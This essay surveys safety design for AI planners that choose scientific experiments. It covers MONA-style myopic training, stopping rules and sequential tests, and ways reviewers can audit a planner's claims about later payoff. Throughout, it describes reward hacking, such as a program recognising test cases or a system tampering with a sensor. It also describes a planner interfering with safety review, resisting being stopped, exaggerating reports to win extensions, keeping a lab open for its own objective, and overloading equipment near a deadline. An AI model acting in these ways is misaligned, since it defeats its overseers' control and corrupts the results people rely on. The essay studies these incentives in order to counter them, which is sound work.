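MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding test, the model could write a program that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. A system that chooses experiments could similarly tamper with a sensor. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but a six-month experiment may be impossible to divide. Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a highly capable agent could exploit its overseer's approval.

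### Approving preparatory experiments

MONA's idea carries over to experimental design if the system scores each experiment by its expected information gain (EIG) plus a person's approval:

$$\text{score}(\xi)=\mathrm{EIG}(\xi\mid h)+a(\xi,h)$$

The approval $a(\xi,h)$ is the overseer's estimate, in bits, of what the remaining experiments will yield if experiment $\xi$ comes first. In the earlier example with two tests to find $z$, an accurate overseer would produce these scores for the first choice:

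| First test | EIG | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads $r$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: reads $z$ XOR $r$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: reads $z$ with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.742 |

With approval, the system runs A or B first. It then needs no approval to choose the other one, and it learns $z$ completely. Without approval, it runs C twice and gains 0.742 bits, so the cap reduces the information gained by about a quarter. If C is available only once, the reduction is almost half.

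The overseer can be quite unsure whether a later test will work and still make the right choice. Suppose test B may be out of order when its turn comes, with C as the fallback. Starting with A is better as long as B has more than a 45% chance of working.

Mistaken approval can be worse than no approval. Suppose test D reads an unrelated random bit, but the overseer wrongly approves it as the best preparation after reading a persuasive proposal. The system runs D, learns nothing about $z$, and has one test left. That test can yield at most 0.531 bits, less than the 0.742 bits the system would have gained without any approval.

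Software could calculate the approval by simulating the remaining test, but the system would then be a planner with a horizon of 2. This would be harmless if the only options were tests A, B and C. If the options included interfering with a safety review, the simulation would raise that option's score for any extra information it produced. Human judgement is valuable here because a person can approve test A as preparation and give the interference no approval.

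The results also depend on what the overseer looks for. Heath warns that approving experiments for producing statistically significant results would encourage selective data collection, while approving only those that follow a preregistered plan might be too restrictive to discover anything. Approval also can't help find a useful combination of experiments that nobody has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about the Go program AlphaGo, which beat a champion with the help of a move that at first looked like a blunder to top players and that MONA would probably not have learned.

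### When the price is worth paying

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that choosing by step-by-step scores can be arbitrarily worse than planning, but that looking one step further avoids some of the traps. A horizon of 2 is therefore a possible compromise. It finds tests A and B without human approval. In the lease example, it also gives the planner no reason to secure the laboratory unless closure is certain, because securing it sacrifices one experiment to protect only one other. But if a single email could secure the laboratory without taking time away from experiments, doing so would be worthwhile even with a horizon of 2.

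A stricter cap is worth its price if it prevents enough harm. Suppose each experiment costs \$2,000 and a greedy campaign needs 15 experiments to match a planned campaign of ten, roughly as the survey with a budget suggests. The cap then costs \$10,000 per campaign. To justify that cost, it must lower the probability of a \$1 million incident by more than one percentage point per campaign.

It would take many trials to establish this. Even 300 capped campaigns without an incident would show only, with 95% confidence, that the capped rate is below about 1%. The uncapped rate would have to be at least a percentage point higher under the same rewards and the same access to the laboratory. The capped system would also have to gather useful information, because otherwise its good record might come from incompetence, as it may have in Heath's runs. The approval would have to come from people who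 don't know the right answer in advance. Nobody seems to have run such a test for experiment selection.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. More recent experience gives some reason to reconsider caps. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The company describes the model's persistence as a source of risk, because a longer run gives the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A cap on the number of steps would limit those opportunities directly, whereas a shorter training horizon might not. For a policy that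 can only place sensors and cannot otherwise affect its laboratory, a cap would not be worth even a small loss of information, because there would be no incentive for it to remove.

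## Who decides when the campaign ends?

The simplest way to end a campaign is to fix the number of experiments or the budget in advance. People can also set a stopping rule beforehand, such as "stop when one hypothesis reaches 95% probability", or let the planning system decide after each result whether to continue. The choice affects how many experiments are wasted and what a planner has a reason to influence.

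### Why an objective without costs never stops

A single result can increase uncertainty. Suppose one of eight hypotheses has a probability of 90% and the other seven are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.75 bits. If an error-free test of the leading hypothesis rules it out, seven equally likely hypotheses remain and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. But this happens one time in ten, and otherwise the test confirms the hypothesis and the entropy falls to zero. On average 0.28 bits remain, so the test has an EIG of 0.47 bits.

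Expected information gain (EIG) is never negative. The prior is the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, and a mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. Maximising information alone therefore never provides a reason to end the campaign.

To give it one, charge a cost $c$ for each experiment, in the same units as the information, and let stopping be worth zero. With at most $n$ experiments left, the Bellman recursion becomes

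$$V_n(h)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid h,\xi}\big[g(h,\xi,y)-c+V_{n-1}(h')\big]\Big\},\qquad V_0(h)=0.$$

The planner solves this backwards, as before, and stops whenever continuing has no positive value.

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* proves a similar rule for any fixed way of choosing designs and checks it on a problem with an exact solution. In that problem, the total information gained about an unknown quantity is 2.20 nats after one measurement, 2.55 after two, 2.75 after three and 2.89 after four. If measurements have no cost, it is best to take all four. If each costs 0.25 nats, it is best to stop after two, because the third would add only 0.20. If each costs 0.5 nats, it is best to stop after one. The measured values don't affect how much uncertainty remains in this model, so fixing the number of measurements in advance does as well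 as any adaptive rule.

### Stopping one step too early

A one-step rule stops the campaign as soon as no single experiment has an EIG above its cost. This is correct if returns diminish in the strict sense of adaptive submodularity, because an experiment that isn't worth its cost now never will be. Otherwise, the rule can stop too early. Suppose only tests A and B from the earlier example are available, at a cost of 0.1 bits each. Neither test alone gives any information about $z$, so the rule stops before running either, even though running both would yield 1 bit for a total cost of 0.2 bits.

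A one-step calculation is also enough in the *Pandora's Box* problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps only the best prize. Suppose a box costs 10 to open and contains 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Opening it is worthwhile only if the best prize so far is below 80, because at 80 the expected gain, $0.5\times(100-80)=10$, equals the cost. The searcher calculates this limit for every box, opens the boxes in order from the highest limit to the lowest, and stops when the best prize so far is at least as good as every remaining limit.

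This is optimal because the boxes are independent. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes Bayesian optimisation with a cost per sample as the same problem with correlated boxes. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) derives a stopping rule from it, but the rule is approximate because the boxes are correlated. It can undervalue a box that is useful mainly for showing which others to open.

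### Wald's test

Some campaigns can stop early without affecting the result. If one contaminated sample in 30 is enough to reject a batch, the inspector can stop at the first one, because later samples can't change the verdict. *Average sample number*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the average number of samples as $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is contaminated and $n$ is the maximum number of samples. With $p=0.1$ and $n=30$, the inspector needs 9.6 samples on average.

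While working on a problem for the US Navy, Abraham Wald found a more general way to reduce the number of trials. The Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* instead stops when the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 0.5, and the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of error either way. Each measurement $x$ changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by

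$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid 0.5)}{p(x\mid 0)}=0.5x-0.125.$$

The experimenter adds up these numbers and stops in favour of a mean of 0.5 when the sum reaches $\ln 19=2.94$, or in favour of a mean of 0 when it reaches $-2.94$. The 19 comes from $0.95/0.05$ and corresponds to a posterior probability of 95% if both means were equally likely at first.

If the mean is 0.5, each measurement adds 0.125 to the sum on average. The sum ends at 2.94 in 95% of cases and at $-2.94$ in 5%, which averages 2.65. By Wald's lemma, this average equals the average number of measurements times the average step, so the test takes $2.65/0.125$, or about 21 measurements on average. By symmetry, the answer is the same if the mean is 0. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs $\big((1.645+1.645)/0.5\big)^2$, or about 43.

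This calculation assumes that the sum lands exactly on a threshold, but it overshoots by about 0.3, so the test as described takes about 24 measurements on average and errs about 4% of the time. Lowering both thresholds by 0.3 restores the 5% error rate and the average of 21 measurements.

In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, under either hypothesis, of any test with error rates at least as low. The guarantee doesn't cover true means between the two hypothesized values. If the true mean is 0.25, the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, and the average length increases to about 35 observations. Individual runs can last far longer than 43, so a laboratory that uses the test still needs to cap the number of observations.

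### Looking at the data repeatedly

Wald's thresholds allow for a look at the data after every measurement, but an ordinary significance test at the 5% level doesn't. If the experimenter looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 14%. This is lower than $1-0.95^5$, or 23%, because later looks include the earlier data. With ten looks, the rate is nearly 20%, as Klim McPherson showed in 1974 in work described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain to appear eventually, even if there is no effect, so a system that is rewarded for significant results and chooses its own end date could always get one.

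*Group-sequential* boundaries correct this by using a stricter significance threshold at each look. The table gives the threshold for each of five looks under two common schemes, both of which keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a final result at the 3% level does not count as significant. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary almost never stops a trial at the first look, and its threshold at the last look is only slightly stricter than that of a single-look test. McPherson calculated that ten looks require a significance level of 1.07% at each look. He also emphasised that the protocol should specify the number and timing of the looks.

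Many Bayesians reply that none of this is necessary. Let $s(h)$ be the probability that the rule stops the campaign at history $h$. It depends on the results but not directly on $\theta$, so it cancels from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid h,\text{stopped})=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(h\mid\theta)\,s(h)}{\int p(\theta')\,p(h\mid\theta')\,s(h)\,d\theta'}=p(\theta\mid h)$$

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) discusses a related property called *calibration*. If the truth varies across campaigns as the prior assumes, 19 in 20 of the campaigns that end with posterior odds of 19 to 1 are right, whatever rule was used to stop them. In Wald's example, the likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 19 in favour of the wrong mean, even with unlimited looks at the data.

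Bayesian odds stay calibrated under optional stopping only if the prior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, and several standard default methods violate this condition. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports a simulation in which the stated odds after an early stop were, on average, well above the true odds. Calibration also holds only on average over the prior. For a particular effect size, the odds were wrong even without optional stopping, and more so with it. A planner with a good model can therefore choose when to stop without distorting its conclusions, but doing so is riskier with a poor prior.

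### Learning when to stop

For continuous designs, the recursion with costs is usually too large to solve exactly. In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, Chen Cheng and Xun Huan train two networks instead. One picks the next design, and the other estimates the value of continuing. The campaign stops when the information gained so far, minus the costs, is at least as high as the total expected from continuing.

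The policy tends to stop too early because its design and stopping networks are trained together. Designs are poor early in training, so the stopping network learns to assign little value to continuing and cuts the simulated campaigns short. The training data then lack the later experiments that could correct this estimate. Cheng and Huan address this by gradually enforcing stopping decisions during training.

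This was tested on a search for a contaminant source with a moving sensor and at most four readings. At a cost of 0.5 nats per reading, ordinary training produced a policy that stopped after an average of about 2.4 readings. With the remedy, the policy took slightly more than three and scored substantially higher. In one example, with both policies starting from the same point, the first stopped after two readings with 0.44 nats of information, for a net score of −0.56. The second took three readings and gained 3.70 nats, for a net score of 2.20. At a cost of 0.8 nats, the two policies stopped at different points but scored about the same. With no cost, both always used all four readings, as the theory predicts.

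Simple thresholds did worse in several of the tests. A rule that stops once the score passes 1.8, for example, ends some campaigns just before a large gain and lets others continue long after their best point. Cheng and Huan also prove that the chain rule for information still holds when the results determine the length of the campaign. A system therefore can't raise its expected information gain by stopping after a lucky result.

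### Running past the planned end

Most trained policies can't end a campaign, so people may end it earlier or later than the training assumed. The DAD network trained for 30 experiments also performed well at other lengths. DAD did worse in a harder test, where Hedman and colleagues trained it for 20 questions about choosing between money now and money later, then asked 40. It gained only about 1.0 nats from the last 24 questions, while Step-DAD, which they retrained after questions 8 and 16, gained at least 4.2. The extra length doesn't explain all of the difference, because Step-DAD was also well ahead in 20-question campaigns.

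In the search for hidden sources, Kerrigan and colleagues found that giving DAD's network the number of the current experiment raised its total from about 12.1 to 15.5 nats with one type of network and from 5.7 to 14.3 with another. But this input may make it riskier to extend the campaign, since the network then receives experiment numbers that never occurred in training.

### When the planner can influence the end date

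Fixing the number of experiments in advance has a safety advantage over a stopping rule that depends on results, because no result can change the number. Suppose a company wants to know whether a coating is toxic and will end the campaign as soon as it has the answer, but the objective also counts information about four other properties. The toxicity test yields 1 bit, and a test of each other property yields 0.9 bits. A greedy chooser tests toxicity first, which ends the campaign. A long-horizon planner leaves that test until last and collects 4.6 bits. The stopping rule lets the planner extend the campaign, even though nobody explicitly gave it that option. The company could prevent this by counting only information about toxicity.

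If the planner decides when to end the campaign, it considers only the costs its designers included. A fee per experiment covers money and time but not an owner's worry about safety, so people still need the power to stop the campaign. The planner decides whether to stop by estimating the net value of continuing, and this estimate also measures what it would lose if someone else stopped the campaign.

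A penalty on each measurement reduces the planner's incentive to resist being stopped. In the problem with four measurements, the expected gain from continuing after the first measurement is 0.69 nats without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.25 nats per measurement, the net gain falls to 0.09 nats, and after the second measurement it is zero. The planner would stop at that point anyway, so it has no incentive to resist.

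If people set a limit on the campaign and the objective ignores everything after it, the planner has no incentive to keep the laboratory open past the limit. If people grant extensions based on the planner's own reports, and the objective counts what it would learn in the extra time, the planner has an incentive to exaggerate. It is safer to treat each extension as a new campaign with a new objective. People can let the planner stop early, but only they can extend the limit.

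| Arrangement | Main practical weakness | How a planner could delay the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number or budget | Ignores how clear the answer already is | By persuading people to extend it |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | May run very long without an upper limit | By postponing the result that triggers it |
| System decides | Depends on its model and its stated costs | By choosing to continue |

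### What happens near the deadline

A deadline also makes everything after it worthless to the planner. Suppose an experiment normally yields 1 unit of information, but overloading the instrument yields 1.2 units and has a 10% chance of ruining it for good. Overloading gains 0.2 units now but has a 10% chance of losing all the remaining experiments, so it is worthwhile only if they are worth less than 2 units. In a campaign of 30, the planner runs the first 28 experiments normally and overloads the instrument in the last two, which leaves the next team with a 19% chance of inheriting a broken instrument.

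A greedy chooser always acts as a planner would on the last day, so it overloads the instrument every time. Over 30 experiments, it gains about 11.5 units on average, while the planner gains 30.3. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the incentive to protect the laboratory's future, but it also removes the incentive to look after the equipment.

A reward of more than 2 units for handing over a working instrument would keep the planner careful to the end. Unspent money needs a reward too, because if the budget expires with the campaign and experiments carry no charge, the planner will spend what is left on experiments that yield almost no information. But a reward for leaving the laboratory open would bring back the incentive that the deadline was supposed to remove.

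People could also hide the end date, for example by letting a lottery end the campaign with a probability of 10% after each experiment. The planner then never knows that an experiment is the last. It always expects about nine more experiments, so it never overloads the instrument. But it also always has just as much to gain from continuing, which gives it a constant reason to interfere with the lottery if it can. A fixed limit with a reward for the condition of the equipment is safer if the planner might influence whoever controls the end date.

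## Can an experiment justified by its later payoff be checked?

When a planner recommends an uninformative experiment, a reviewer cannot tell the reason from the proposal alone. The experiment may prepare for a better one, the planner may have miscalculated, or the experiment may serve some other purpose, such as keeping the laboratory open.

### Writing the promise down

Because the Bellman recursion separates immediate from later information, a reviewer can compare a proposed experiment $\xi$ with the greedy choice $g$ in two parts:

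$$\text{advantage}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(h'_\xi)]-\mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(h'_g)]}_{\text{extra information later}}-\underbrace{\big(\mathrm{EIG}(g\mid h)-\mathrm{EIG}(\xi\mid h)\big)}_{\text{information given up now}}$$

Here $h'_\xi$ and $h'_g$ are the histories after each experiment. In the earlier example with two tests to find $z$, a planner that proposes test A could file this record:

| Entry | Test A instead of test C |
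|---|---|
| Information now | 0 bits |
| Information given up now | 0.531 bits |
| Expected later information | 1 bit, from test B |
| Later information after the greedy choice | 0.211 bits, from repeating C |
| Net advantage | 0.789 − 0.531 = 0.258 bits |

A promise can be accurate and still be unacceptable. In the lease example, a planner with 30 periods left gives up 1 unit to secure the laboratory and correctly promises 29 units later. The reviewer also needs to know how much of that later information depends on changing the laboratory, and can find out by recalculating the promise without the change. If the risk of closure stays at 10% per period, the 29 units shrink to 8.6, so about 20 of them come from keeping the laboratory open. Test A's promise doesn't shrink, because the test changes only what the experimenter knows. The same calculation would also reduce the value of moving a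 sensor early to a good position, so people still have to judge which changes are acceptable.

### Recalculating the promise

A reviewer can write a separate simulation of the proposed campaign. For tests A and B, the reviewer can check the four combinations of $z$ and $r$ by hand. Larger problems need random simulation, and the reviewer should draw new random numbers because a planner that compares many plans using noisy estimates tends to pick one it has overrated. If ten plans are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 nats, the highest estimate is too high by 0.77 nats on average. With 100 plans, the average error rises to 1.25 nats. A fresh simulation of the chosen plan removes this bias.

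Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, measured how much noisy estimates worsen the choice of design in a problem with ten adjustable settings. Optimisers that treated the estimates as exact fell 0.33 short of the best possible score on average, and using 16 times as many samples in part of the calculation reduced this shortfall only to 0.28. A method that spread its choices over many designs, and favoured some only as far as the estimates justified, had a shortfall of 0.08, which the same increase in samples reduced to 0.02.

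A second simulation can find programming mistakes and lucky estimates, but a reviewer who uses the planner's model will repeat that model's errors. If the planner and reviewer both assume that test B is faultless, both will calculate 1 bit.

### Asking what comes next

The reviewer can ask which experiment would follow each possible result, and check that each of these experiments will be available and affordable. For test A, the plan is to run B whatever the result and then combine the two readings. COPEx's scenario trees provide such a plan if they include more than one imagined result per design.

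A planner could also give a plausible plan that had nothing to do with its choice. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) proposes testing for this by forbidding the follow-up and running the planner again. The *strategic link score* is the resulting drop in the probability of the preparatory step. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent makes a detour to fetch a key that opens the door to a shortcut. When the door is blocked, the agent no longer fetches the key.

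The same test works for A and B. Without B, running A and then C yields 0.531 bits, while running C twice yields 0.742, so a sound planner drops A. A planner that still proposes A has made an error, or its choice has some other cause.

Linked experiments also need to be approved together. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez generated 100 random environments in which preparatory actions took a little time and opened shortcuts. In the worst cases, agents that followed only some of the recommendations did worse than if they had followed none. Presenting linked recommendations as a package prevented this. A laboratory that approves A and later replaces B with C likewise ends up with less information than if it had chosen greedily.

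If the preparation has two possible uses, the score can miss a link unless a reviewer forbids both, because forbidding only one leaves the other available.

Blocking a later option can also reveal how far ahead a system plans, even if nobody can inspect the system. In a traffic simulation, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed a road beyond the last of ten junctions. Drivers mostly changed their route only at the ninth junction, although the best response was to leave the road at the first. A laboratory that has capped its planner's horizon could check the cap by forbidding an experiment many steps ahead and seeing how early the planner's choices change.

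### Changing the model

A reviewer who doubts the model can vary its assumptions until the recommendation changes. If test B gives wrong answers at random, A and B together still beat two readings of C as long as B errs less than about 4% of the time. The reviewer can then ask whoever maintains the instrument whether B's error rate is below that threshold.

Abdulsamad and colleagues automate this kind of caution. They treat design as a game in which the experimenter chooses an experiment and an opponent then picks the least favourable truth within a set distance of the model. The solution is a modified EIG with a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary EIG, and lower values express less trust in the model. Near 1, it is roughly

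$$\mathrm{EIG}-\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\times\text{variance of the information gained},$$

so it penalises experiments whose payoff is unpredictable.

The test of this method compared two versions of something, using 100 subjects whose results varied more than the model assumed. The ordinary EIG assigned 41 subjects to the first version and led to a typical error of 0.106 in the estimated success rates. The most accurate cautious setting reduced the error to 0.071. Errors also fell with random allocation, so part of the improvement came from the method's more cautious way of updating beliefs. But the cautious setting assigned all 100 subjects to the second version, so a reviewer who wanted evidence about both versions would have to reject that design.

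The method also can't account for anything the model rules out, because its measure of distance is infinite for a truth that produces results to which the model gives zero probability. If the model gives test B no chance of error, even the most cautious setting excludes a faulty B, so someone has to add the possibility of a fault to the model first.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas et al., 2025) reports that a related method does about as well as the ordinary EIG when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a measure that favours experiments likely to expose a faulty model. A laboratory could use either before an expensive preparation. This may be worthwhile because, as *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive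 experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) hypothesises, the more wrong a model is, the less accurately it will predict which experiments are informative.

### Comparing promises with results

Over many campaigns, a laboratory can compare the promised information with what it actually gained. The drop in the planner's own uncertainty is a poor measure of this. If test B is wrong one time in ten but the planner trusts it completely, the planner's uncertainty falls to zero every time and every promise appears to have been kept. A better score for each campaign is

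$$\log_2\frac{p(\theta_{\text{true}}\mid\text{final history})}{p(\theta_{\text{true}}\mid\text{history before the proposal})}.$$

If the model is right, the score averages to the expected information gain. The score is negative if the planner becomes more confident in a wrong answer. To compute the score, the laboratory has to learn the true answer eventually, for example from a slower reference test.

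The number of campaigns needed depends on how much the scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall $d$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a laboratory needs about

$$n=\Big(\frac{(1.64+0.84)\,s}{d}\Big)^2$$

campaigns, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the planner promises 2 bits, the true average is 1.5 and $s$ is 1 bit. The laboratory then needs 25 campaigns. If the true average is 1.8, it needs about 155.

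These figures show whether the promise was accurate, but not whether the preparation beats the greedy choice, which is the reason for choosing it. To test that, the laboratory could toss a coin in each campaign to decide which of the two to run first. Detecting an advantage of 0.5 bits would take about 100 campaigns, half starting with each experiment.

Forecasts of the median are simpler to check, because half of the results should exceed them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to forecast the median gain from a single run of a proposed experiment. If only 30% of results exceed their forecasts, about 37 results are enough to detect the bias.

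Claims by current language models that an experiment will pay off later probably need such checks. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time. But their probabilities scored no better than always answering 50%, and both models, like every other model tested, shifted their probabilities more than the evidence justified.

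A model that updates too strongly on test results will overestimate how much information a test will provide. Suppose a hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, and either result of a test justifies odds of 2 to 1 for or against it. The expected gain is 0.08 bits. A model that shifts to 4 to 1 would calculate an expected gain of 0.28 bits, more than three times as much.

Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller model to give accurate probabilities and used it to calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of each available experiment. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 for models that simply named an experiment. When the trained model simply named one, it did no better than the others. The size of the lead is uncertain because a version of the trained model also measured the information gained. Judged by belief in the correct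 answer, the lead over Claude Opus 5 was slight. The method looks only one experiment ahead, so nobody has yet used it to test claims about what later experiments will yield.

### Do explanations help the reviewer?

Many planners reduce all future rewards to a single number. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drone that values one route at 3.52 and another at 3.26. The first route offers several coins along the way and the second a treasure chest at the end, but the two numbers don't show this. Towers and colleagues retrained game-playing agents to predict each of the next several rewards separately, with little loss of performance. An experiment planner built this way would report (0, 1) for test A and (0.531, 0.211) for test C, which is most of the record above.

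Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the probability of chosen events at each future step. In their taxi simulation, these predictions show that the taxi will refuel first if it has 9 units of fuel but go straight to the passenger if it has 10. Compared with exact calculations, the predictions had a tiny average error, but the largest errors in a probability reached about 0.28 for actions the taxi took and 0.78 for actions it didn't take. The errors for untaken actions matter to a reviewer who asks why the planner rejected the greedy choice, because the answer depends on predictions about such an action.

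Work on explaining Bayesian optimisation mostly concerns the next experiment. Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, calculate how much each setting contributes to a proposal's score, and whether that contribution comes from an expected good result or from reducing uncertainty. They simulated reviewers who could overrule an optimiser adjusting a robotic back support. For all 15 people whose preferences they modelled, reviewers who used the explanations did better than those who didn't. But when the simulated reviewers knew much less about the problem, every reviewer-optimiser team did worse than the optimiser alone, so a veto is useful only if the reviewer knows something the optimiser doesn't.

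In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 participants to adjust a virtual egg cooker, starting from an optimiser's recommendation. Explanations of which settings to change helped participants succeed more often and in fewer attempts, and bar charts, rules and text worked equally well. The study measured how well people tuned the machine, not whether they could spot a bad recommendation. No published study seems to have tested whether explanations help people distinguish a useful preparatory experiment from a useless one.

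### Trained policies and audit scores

A DAD network's output doesn't show which later experiment is supposed to justify the first. Blocking a follow-up is also harder, because it requires training a new network, which may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the block.

It is safer to use audit scores to decide how much to trust a planner and when to withdraw it than to train the planner on them. Rewarding a planner for the information eventually gained would bring back the outcome rewards that MONA removes. Rewarding it for accurate predictions of that gain has a similar problem, because a planner can also make its predictions accurate by steering the campaign towards predictable experiments. Selecting planners by their audit scores would create the same pressure.

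### What a reviewer can establish today

For a small problem with a few possible results, a reviewer can check the entire claimed payoff, taking the model as given. If the planner can be rerun on request, as COPEx can, the reviewer can also check that the follow-up is possible, block it to see whether the planner's choice changes, and find how wrong the model would have to be to change the recommendation. The reviewer can run the same blocking test on a language-model agent. The result is better evidence than the agent's written reasons because it shows what the agent does when the follow-up is unavailable.

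Many laboratories run too few campaigns to build a reliable track record. At three a year, collecting 25 takes more than eight years. The information given up now is the easiest figure to check, because it needs only one-step calculations. A laboratory could limit the total information its planner may give up for unproven later payoffs. This would limit waste but not harm, since an email that secures the laboratory's funding may give up no information.
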